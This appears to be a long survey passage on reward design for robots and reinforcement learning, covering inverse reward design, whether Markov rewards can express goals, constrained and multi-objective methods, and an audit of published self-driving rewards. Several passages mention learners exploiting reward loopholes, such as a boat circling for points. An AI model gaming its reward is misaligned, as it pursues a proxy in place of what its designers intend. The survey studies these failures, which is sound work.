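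Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps themselves. A person paid only to move boxes would still walk around a vase in the way, knowing that breaking it would be wrong and could lose them money or their job. What counts as wrong depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, a broken vase may not matter, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robot will need some way to predict what a community would consider wrong, but they offer no method for doing this.

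Inverse reward design instead makes the robot cautious where the written reward leaves gaps. A robot that had never encountered a vase during design would go around it, but it might also go around a harmless doormat, and it would do so even if the patients were waiting.

Later work has extended the argument. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, for which a complete reward would have to cover every possible pair of input and output. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, random behaviour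 is safe, and a system with the right limits on its capabilities produces valuable outcomes. Because the model assumes a fixed objective, it doesn't cover a designer who keeps revising the reward.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a person with enough time could in principle write down their preferences. They call a designer's uncertainty about which reward would match those preferences, before doing that work, "specification uncertainty". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are less optimistic because they think what counts as acceptable depends on how a community would react and can't be reduced to one person's preferences.

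### What the inference has to assume

Inverse reward design still requires foresight, because the robot needs a set of candidate objectives that includes the true one or one close to it. In the lava example, suppose the lowest candidate value for lava is −5, although the designer would have said −100. The direct route then has a worst case of −8, so the robot drives over the lava.

The method also needs features that distinguish the things people care about. If the robot's camera can't tell lava from dirt, every candidate objective gives both the same value, and the robot has no reason for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. A weighted sum of red, green and blue is unlikely to represent anyone's preferences about terrain, so the inference would probably fail.

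The robot's conclusions also depend on its model of the designer. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 in the lava example reduces the robot's confidence about grass from 98% to 73%, and nothing in the written reward indicates which value is right. The formula also treats mistakes as random, whereas a real designer might make the same mistake every time, such as underrating comfort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies with people.

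The robot also needs correct information about which environments the designer considered. If it wrongly assumed that the designer had tested it near lava, it could take the −1 as a judgement that lava is harmless. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a related error, in which the robot is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst possible for their true objective among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot becomes more confident in the opposite objective.

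Even if all the assumptions hold, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, and two later projects did something similar.

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the software repeatedly offers the designer a few rewards to choose from. The paper's example is a program that buys flights for someone who would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. The designer penalises stops, sees the program buy the right flight and considers the job done. Overnight flights never caused a mistake in testing, so the designer doesn't penalise them, and the program later buys one. The software can reveal the omission by offering two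 rewards, one of which leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight and the other to a 6-dollar overnight flight. The designer wouldn't have bought either, but the choice between them shows that overnight flights matter.

In simulation, small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. The designers were simulated here too. The method still can't infer a weight for a feature missing from the design environment, such as lava.

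In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) changed the environment instead. Their software looks for road situations in which a revised reward would reveal most about the intended objective, then asks the designer for that revision. They tested it with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards written for random situations or for the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed.

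The software also found situations in which the car narrowly missed a collision without breaking any of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring. A designer who only counted violations would have overlooked these. However, the software can only propose situations its simulator can generate, so it would never show the designer lava on the road unless someone had thought to include it.

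## What a single number per step can and cannot express, 2018 to 2023

Inverse reward design and its successors look for a list of weights that matches what the designer wants, and they assume that one exists. But for some fairly ordinary goals, no choice of numbers will make the reward rank behaviour as the designer would. From 2019 onwards, several research groups worked out when this happens.

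### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives at each step. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a squirrel maximising its food or a kitchen robot maximising cleanliness would need many of these abilities. They wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods for handling several objectives separately as solutions to special cases.

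Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the single number is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They accept that maximising one reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that no single signal could combine an animal's several drives, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. This argument is not very convincing, because a single reward can depend on the animal's condition. For example, the best reward Singh and colleagues found for their simulated animal was one table covering both hunger and thirst.

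Two of their other points are harder to answer. First, a learner that has only seen the total can't tell what produced it, so it can't adapt to changed priorities as quickly as a learner that receives separate scores. Second, no weighted sum will select certain trade-offs between objectives. A single number might therefore be enough to produce intelligent behaviour but still be unable to express what a particular designer wants.

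### Four conditions on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms give the conditions under which a person's preferences fit a single number at all. They concern choices between gambles, which here are gambles over complete runs of a robot:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
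- **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, each run can be assigned a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Otherwise, no such utilities exist. The continuity condition guarantees that an indifference point exists.

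Critics dispute each condition. Some people may be unable to compare two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent between them. Continuity fails for someone who would not accept the slightest extra risk of a crash, however much time it saved.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also found that people's choices often break the conditions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues answer that a person can have a rational goal and still pursue it irrationally. That defends the theory but doesn't help designers much, because they have to get the reward numbers from real people's judgements.

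### From a score for the run to a number for each step

The four conditions provide a utility for the whole run, whereas a reward function has to give a number after each step. That number could be the change in the run's utility at that step, but it might then depend on everything that had happened so far. The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current situation and action.

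Bowling and colleagues identified the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible. If the same step comes before two different runs, it must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. They proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount factor γ satisfy:

utility of a step followed by a run = r(step) + γ(step) × utility of the run

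The preferences determine the discount factors and, up to a positive multiple, the rewards. Bowling and colleagues later added a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Suppose an office manager minds the mail robot's second bump much more than its first. The manager values a run with no bumps at 0, a run with one at −5 and a run with two at −50. The first two runs differ in value by 5. Adding a bump at the start of each turns them into runs with one and two bumps, which differ by 45. The difference is now 9 times as large, which breaks the fifth condition.

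The manager's preferences still meet the other four conditions, so the designer can solve the problem by adding the number of earlier bumps to the robot's description of its situation. The reward can then be −5 for the first bump and −45 for the second.

Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step, as Pitis (2019) had proposed in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. Pitis assigns values of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle one and 50 to staying on the high one, as well as values to four routes that involve jumping.

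If the discount factor is fixed at 0.9, the values for the high path and the four mixed routes imply that the low path is worth −30 and the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the two paths in the wrong order. Pitis showed that any other fixed factor below 1 also reverses the order. Yet the assigned values satisfy seven axioms for rational planning, which allow the discount factor to depend on the situation and the action.

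A fixed discount factor can still give the best policy its correct value. The errors are in the values of worse policies, and they matter in practice because learning algorithms often stop at one of these policies.

### Keeping to the same side of the corridor

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer who would accept any of several policies can always find a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. In some cases no such reward exists. For example, none works for a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

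A smaller case shows why this fails. Suppose a robot passes through two stretches of corridor and can keep left or right in each. The designer doesn't mind which side it picks but wants it to stay on that side, so that people can predict where it will be. In the first stretch, the reward is *a* for keeping left and *b* for keeping right. In the second, it is *c* for left and *d* for right.

| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
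|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

The designer can work around this by requiring a particular side, since a reward can easily make "always keep left" the best policy. Alternatively, the designer can include the robot's first choice in its description of the second stretch, so that the reward can depend on whether the robot switched sides.

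Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. It turns each requirement into an inequality between returns and solves the inequalities together. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four situations and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, so it is more useful for studying the problem than for designing a real robot's reward.

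They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Participants in Ratner and colleagues' studies found it hard to write one reward for five environments, although a good one existed. If every fix a designer makes breaks the behaviour in another environment, there may be no reward that works in all of them.

### Risk and the ability to turn back

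Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined tasks that involve avoiding risk, keeping options open or balancing several objectives. Skalse and Abate required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best one. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist as long as that policy takes a fixed action in each situation.

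Their example of risk is a choice between a guaranteed 5 points and a 50% chance of 11 points. The gamble averages 5.5, so a learner that maximises expected reward takes it, although many people would choose the 5. If this is the only choice in the run, the designer can make the learner choose the 5 by lowering the 11 to 9, which reduces the gamble's average to 4.5.

The difficulty arises when points build up over a run. Suppose the designer values a run at the square root of its total points, which makes each extra point worth less than the last:

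| Points so far | Value of taking 5 | Average value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | Take 5 |
| 100 | 10.25 | 10.27 | Gamble |

The better choice depends on the points the robot already has, but a Markov reward can't depend on them unless they are part of the situation. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects every curved measure of the total. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. In a particular environment, many of those runs may be impossible, and a curved measure may then work, as it did in the single choice above. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work anywhere else.

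A designer may require a robot to keep its options open, for example by always being able to return to the start. The robot doesn't have to go back, but it must never drive down a step that it can't climb. In a known building, the designer can list every place the robot couldn't return from and penalise it for entering any of them, but the list will be wrong in a new building. Skalse and Abate proved that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary reward expresses a requirement of this kind in every environment.

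Skalse and Abate called an earlier version of their paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, but Bowling and colleagues say that their own result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. The two groups agree on the mathematics. Skalse and Abate count avoiding risk and keeping options open as goals, so for them a single counterexample is enough to refute the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions a goal has to meet and identify which condition each counterexample breaks.

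*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with other ways of stating a goal. One is the reward machine, which tracks the stage a task has reached and can give a different reward at each stage.

### A balanced policy that no weights select

When a task has several objectives, each with its own reward, Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can rank policies correctly only if the designer's ranking matches some weighted sum of the objectives. Three policies are enough to show what this rules out. Each has an average score for speed and one for safety:

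| Policy | Speed | Safety | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

If the weight on speed is w and the weight on safety is 1 − w, the fast policy scores 10w and the cautious one 10 × (1 − w). These add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. The balanced policy always scores 4, so it never ranks first, even though neither of the other policies beats it on both speed and safety. A designer who wanted the balanced policy could not get it by adjusting the weights, which would only switch the robot between the fast policy and the cautious one.

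If the balanced policy scored 6 on both, any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. So whether a designer can reach a compromise by adjusting the weights depends on which policies are possible, and the designer usually doesn't know that in advance.

One reply is that nobody should want the balanced policy. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the fast and cautious policies averages 5 for speed and 5 for safety, which beats the balanced policy's 4 and 4. The reply is correct if only the averages matter, as they might for a company that adds up the results of thousands of identical trips.

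Tossing a coin may not satisfy someone who wants every trip to be balanced, because a passenger who takes one trip doesn't get the average. Half of the robot's trips score 0 for safety and the other half score 0 for speed. If the value of a trip is its lower score, all of these trips are worth 0, while a trip that scores 4 on both is worth 4. Even a designer who is happy with the coin toss can't specify it with a weighted sum. At equal weights, the fast policy, the cautious policy and every mixture of them tie at 5, so the robot could drive recklessly on every trip for the same score.

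A designer who cares about each trip can still use a single reward by adding a term. The robot could keep track of both scores and receive the lower one as its reward at the end of the trip. No change to the weights on the original two terms would have the same effect.

Robots that plan a path instead of learning a policy face this problem too. According to *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023), it arises when a robot can pass an obstacle on more than one side and loses points for being close to it. The paper's remedy is to judge each path only by its largest weighted cost. If cost means the shortfall from a perfect 10 and the weights are equal, the fast and cautious policies each have a largest weighted cost of 5 and the balanced one has 3, so the balanced one is chosen.

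The weighted sum remains common, partly because the alternative takes more computing. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) reports a method that cuts the computing time by a factor of 10 to 100. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) describes a planner that approximates the whole set of best trade-offs in a single search, so nobody has to choose weights beforehand.

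### Setting a limit and letting the algorithm find the price

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as collisions, within a limit. The dynamic window's stopping rule was also a limit, but it applied to each motion separately. In his 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári suggests that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to state with several objectives.

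A common method begins with a weighted sum and adjusts the penalty during training. If the robot has too many collisions, the algorithm raises the penalty for each one, and if it has fewer than the limit allows, the algorithm lowers it. Mathematicians call this adjustable penalty a Lagrange multiplier, and it works as a price. Suppose the mail robot has three possible policies and the designer allows an average of 4 bumps per shift:

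| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Bumps per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 8 |
| Medium | 17 | 2 |
| Slow | 10 | 0 |

When the penalty per bump is zero, the fast policy ranks first but exceeds the limit by 4 bumps, so the penalty rises. The fast policy makes 3 more deliveries than the medium one but has 6 more bumps, so the medium policy ranks first once the penalty per bump exceeds half a delivery. The medium policy stays 2 bumps below the limit, so the penalty falls again. The penalty eventually hovers around half a delivery, with the fast policy used on a third of the shifts and the medium one on the rest. This mixture averages 18 deliveries and exactly 4 bumps.

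The designer does not have to decide in advance how many deliveries a bump is worth. The final exchange rate between the two helps the designer judge whether the limit was sensible. The algorithm also enforces the limit, which Bryson's rule did not do.

Fixing the penalty at half a delivery per bump from the start would not ensure that the robot stays within the bump limit. At that penalty the fast and medium policies tie at 16, so the robot could use the fast policy on every shift and have twice the permitted number of bumps. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* describes such problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy while the other keeps changing the penalties.

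Bowling and colleagues show that a constrained goal, such as the mail robot's limit, can break the independence condition. The designer prefers the medium policy to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot instead uses the slow policy on half of its shifts. It then averages 13.5 deliveries and 1 bump if it uses the medium policy on the other half, or 15 deliveries and 4 bumps if it uses the fast one. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the combination with the fast policy. Giving the robot a better memory of its run wouldn't help, because no set of utilities for individual runs matches these preferences.

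Perhaps nobody really has such preferences. With a limit of 4, an average of 4.1 bumps is unacceptable, but reducing the average from 4 to 3 has no value. Because the limit applies to the average, it allows the robot 8 bumps on a third of its shifts. A designer who wants at most 4 bumps on every shift needs a different constraint. But a limit is often easier to justify than an exchange rate, particularly when a law or contract already sets the limit. In *Direct Behavior Specification Via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue that constraints could save much of the work of adjusting rewards by hand, which they call counter-intuitive and prone to reward hacking.

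### Leaving the weights until the robot is in use

Another approach is to train one policy for many sets of weights. The weights change from run to run during training, and the policy receives them as an input along with its sensor readings. The user can then change the robot's behaviour by choosing different weights, without retraining it.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, trained a delivery robot in this way, with seven adjustable settings. These included the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the penalty for getting too close to a collision with another robot or a person, and the maximum speed. They compared it with nine robots, each with one fixed combination of settings, in three simulated environments. The adjustable robot did almost as well as the fixed ones, scoring higher in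 12 of the 27 comparisons and lower in 15.

Five people then chose settings for delivering drinks in a café. They picked the better run from each of 100 pairs of simulated runs in all, while the software learned which settings they liked. In 30 further comparisons with random settings, they preferred the chosen settings 27 times. With a real robot in a real café, they preferred them 28 times out of 30.

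These results show that people can find good weights by comparing behaviour, without seeing a formula. But random settings are a weak baseline, and the same five people chose the settings and judged them. The chosen penalties, −0.91 for a collision or stop and −0.99 for getting too close, were near the researchers' limit of −1, so the participants might have preferred harsher ones.

*Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) describes a robot whose user can adjust how much weight it gives to keeping its distance from a person, arriving quickly and imitating a demonstrated route. The researchers tested 33 combinations of weights in 100 simulated runs each, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in all 3,300 runs. With the greatest weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres. A robot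 trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions came within 0.64 metres.

They also trained two robots with the same rewards but a simpler learning method, which took the weights as an input but didn't use the additional techniques. These robots succeeded in only 45% and 55% of runs and crashed in most of the others. Since the rewards were the same, poor behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the designer chose the wrong numbers.

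The designers still set some numbers by hand. They gave 125 points per metre of progress and subtracted 1,000 for a collision, so a collision cancels 8 metres of progress whatever the user chooses. How a collision compares with a delay depends on the weight the user puts on arriving quickly. With the full weight, the robot loses 10 points at each of its five steps per second, which makes a collision as bad as a 20-second delay. With a tenth of that weight, it is as bad as a 200-second delay. A user who asks the robot to hurry therefore also reduces the penalty for a collision relative to the penalty for delay, probably without realising it. Putting more weight on distance from the person also made the robot drive closer to the furniture.

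Both studies add up the weighted rewards, so adjusting the weights can't select a policy like the balanced one above. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues explicitly assume that a weighted sum captures what each user wants. Their household robot infers a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons or spoken-style instructions, such as a request not to wake a child.

### Which problems better numbers can solve

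The table separates the failures a designer can fix by choosing different weights from those that require a new term, more memory or a different method:

| What the designer wants | Do new weights help? | What else would work? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bumps, when the penalty is too small | Yes | |
| A bicycle that rides to its goal instead of in circles | No | A penalty for moving away from the goal |
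| A balance between speed and safety on every trip | Not always | A term based on the lower score of each trip |
| A robot that keeps to either side but doesn't switch | No | A record of the side it chose first |
| Less risk as points build up over a run | Not in general | A record of the points so far |
| A robot that can always return to the start | Only in a known building | A method that works out where the robot can get back from |
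| At most 4 bumps per shift on average | Not reliably | Constrained learning |

Only the last two rows describe something a Markov reward cannot express even when the designer can add terms and memory. The failures in the middle rows come from the form the designer chose, usually a weighted sum of a few measurements with no record of the past.

Most failures in earlier robots were simpler, and a different reward of the ordinary kind would have fixed them. For example, Xie and colleagues' reward would have ranked a careful robot above a reckless one if the collision penalty had been larger. Malmir and colleagues' service robot may have needed both a smaller timeout penalty and a limit on collisions, and a fixed penalty can't guarantee such a limit.

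## An audit of published self-driving rewards, 2021 to 2023

A collision penalty that is too small is easy to spot once someone adds up the rewards for a whole drive. Knox and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, posted in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals.

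They chose 10 of the papers for close study. Only one of these fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run, so they got the missing details of the other nine from the papers' authors. They then applied eight checks, most of which take only the written reward and some arithmetic:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Papers or rewards affected |
|---|---|---|
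| 1. Unsafe shaping | The designer rewards a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 |
| 2. Wrong order | A run that nearly everyone considers worse has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Wrong risk | Driving ranks above staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained car keeps doing something unwanted that raises its return | One mild case |
| 5. Missing terms | No term measures an outcome that people care about | No count |
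| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details needed to work out what the reward favours | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

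### Rewarding a way of driving

The first check is for reward shaping that could change the best policy. Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward the results people want from a drive, such as arriving, and let the learner work out how to achieve them, rather than reward methods that usually help, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded methods, and they considered two more debatable. Designers gave points for overtaking or for keeping further from other vehicles. They subtracted points for changing lanes, for steering anywhere but straight ahead and for having the turn signal on.

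Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Terms for real results can conflict too, since a penalty for fuel use discourages a burst of acceleration that might avoid a crash. But if those terms are weighted correctly, the car balances fuel against safety the way people want, whereas a car that earns more points for its habits may be getting worse at everything they care about.

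Telling the two kinds of term apart takes judgement. One paper rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which the law requires in some US states.

Eight of the ten papers clearly used shaped rewards, but none of the eight used potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policies stay unchanged, or offered a similar guarantee. None separated the shaping from the true reward, and only three reported the returns of their trained cars. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward favoured the driving that led to the crash.

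### A crash halfway or a parked car

The second check, like Knox's lecture, compares a parked car with a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination. Knox and colleagues assumed that any reasonable group of people would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those ranked the crash higher. The tenth paper's task seemed to make collisions impossible.

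The table shows six of the nine. These returns are undiscounted. Where the papers gave no details, the returns depend on assumptions, such as a 1-kilometre route for driving in a simulated town.

| Task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a route planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
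| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The 2017 reward came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. Each metre of progress earns 1 point. Damage to the car is scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by −0.00002, so a total wreck cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Leaving the lane just before the crash cancels the reward for another 2 metres. The 2018 town-driving reward deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, and a car travelling at 60 km/h earns that much in 0.17 seconds.

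All nine rewards rank a safe arrival first, so a car that could always arrive safely would earn the most reward that way. The order of the other two outcomes matters when the car can't arrive safely, for instance early in training or in thick fog. The audit doesn't show how many crashes these rewards caused, because it compares imagined drives, not trained cars.

One of the seven failures came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say the standards of real roads should not apply to it. Another, the 2020 reward, depends on the assumption that the desired speed is 60 km/h. The parked car scores −3,711 mainly because its speed is so far below that. But the learner sets the desired speed and could lower it almost to zero. A stationary car would then earn a total of around 2,000, far more than for arriving, because it gets points for keeping away from other vehicles. The reward would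 pass the crash test but fail a different one, because the car would do best by never leaving.

### Kilometres per collision

The intersection and crowd rewards rank the three outcomes correctly, so the third check uses the indifference point to measure how much risk each one allows.

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful 10-kilometre drive scores 100 and a crash halfway scores −50. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked tie when:

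p × 100 + (1 − p) × (−50) = 0

This gives p = 1/3. Knox and colleagues convert the result to a distance, which is easier to compare with human driving:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-route the car covers before crashing. Here there is half a successful drive per crash, so the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 kilometres per collision. Equivalently, one success and two crashes cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres, or 10 kilometres per collision. This reward ranks a car that crashes every 11 kilometres above one that stays parked.

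A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work backwards. At 500,000 kilometres per collision, there are 49,999.5 successful drives for each crash. Those drives earn 4,999,950 points, so a crash has to score about −5 million:

| Score for a crash | Success rate at the indifference point | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 33.3% | 10 |
| −1,000 | 90.9% | 105 |
| −100,000 | 99.9% | 10,005 |
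| −5,000,000 | 99.998% | 500,005 |

The target of 500,000 kilometres is close to what experienced human drivers achieve. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), US drivers in their fifties had one police-reported crash for every 511,000 kilometres in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had one for every 112,000. Drivers in their sixties had one for every 668,000, although Knox and colleagues describe the fifties as the safest age.

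As a lower standard, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the sober rate by 37, which gives about 3,000 kilometres per collision. None of the nine rewards required even that level of safety. The strictest, the crowd reward, scores driving and staying parked equally at 1.02 kilometres per collision. For the intersection reward, the figure is 0.11. Knox and colleagues say that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be acceptable under the strictest reward, but 3,000 divided by 1.02 is closer to 3,000. Their appendix also misprints the crowd reward's crash score as −516. Their published result requires the −2,342 in the table above.

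The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures leave out minor collisions that nobody reported to the police, and because the crowd-driving car moves among pedestrians at about 5 km/h, so each kilometre takes it 12 minutes. Even so, hitting something once a kilometre would be unacceptable at any speed.

The result also depends on the score for not driving. In the crowd reward, a car loses 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues scored the parked car as if it had waited the full 120 seconds. If not driving scored 0 instead, it would always score higher than driving, since even a perfect run scores −31.

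### Whether such a car would ever move

A penalty of 5 million points might teach the car never to drive. The car crashes often early in training, so the learning algorithm would correctly treat it as too unsafe to drive, and the car would never get the practice it needs. In the invented example, a car that arrives on 90% of its trips should drive only if a crash loses fewer than 900 points. That limit rises to 9,900 points at a success rate of 99% and to 99,900 at 99.9%.

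Knox and colleagues raise this objection and suggest two solutions. One is to begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. The other is to use a milder penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward is the intended one. They argue against keeping the penalty mild permanently, because the right size for encouraging practice depends on how well the car currently drives, and the definition of good driving shouldn't.

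They didn't test either suggestion, and they leave learning from a reward that passes the first three checks to future work. The last stage might be the hardest, because a car that meets the 500,000-kilometre standard crashes about once in 50,000 trips, so the learner would have very few crashes to learn from.

### The other five checks

The fourth check applies when a trained car keeps doing something unwanted. The designer estimates the return of that run and of the same run with the unwanted part removed. If the worse run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no driving equivalent of the boat that circled for points. The closest case was the racing game, where cars took worse lines partly because they lost points for leaving the middle of the track. The researchers suspect that designers had already found and closed the more obvious loopholes by trial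 and error.

The fifth check is for missing terms, such as passengers' comfort, and the sixth is for outcomes that count twice. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repairs, damage to the car counts twice. A designer could split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, then remove the last part, which the repair penalty already covers. The reward for Malmir and colleagues' service robot would fail the sixth check because two of its terms gave points for the same metre of progress.

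The seventh check concerns how the designers chose the numbers. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it until the trained car drove satisfactorily. The resulting reward may suit only the learning algorithm and training time used during tuning, in which case a later comparison of algorithms would favour the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on these effects when they wrote the paper, but controlled studies followed.

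They consider trial and error reasonable in two situations. A designer can use it to tune a separate shaping reward, because shaping is part of the training method. A designer can also revise the true reward after watching a car drive, as long as watching it changed the designer's mind about what a good drive is.

The eighth check is whether the description is complete. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers that leave out details tend to have worse rewards, but they didn't measure this. They also think that writing everything down might help designers notice their mistakes.

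### Whose preferences, and in what units

The crash test works because almost everybody agrees on the answer. Most choices in driving are harder, partly because the people affected want different things. Knox and colleagues expect the right balance between these people's interests to vary between manufacturers, and even between situations for the same car. This might require many reward functions, or one that takes the situation as an input. They found no research on measuring how well a reward serves a given group of people, and they don't propose a way to weigh each person's interests.

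Even a single passenger's interests are hard to express in a reward function. If the reward counts the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. The harm of stopping short also depends on why the passenger is travelling, since someone going to a pharmacy might need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

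Obeying the law is also hard to score, because the penalties include fines, time in court and possibly prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. A designer could measure passengers' comfort with satisfaction surveys or by observing whether people choose the service again.

Knox and colleagues propose stating all the terms in money, so that the designer can add them without weights. A drive's return would be the expected gain or loss it causes, summed over everyone affected. Where an outcome has no market price, the designer would use what people are willing to pay for it. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained this way.

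Governments already publish some of the prices. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation sets it at $11.6 million for 2020 and $14.2 million for 2025. At the 2025 value, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20. The department's guidance (2025) also puts a value on travel time. A designer could use the two values to calculate how much delay to accept for a given reduction in the risk of death.

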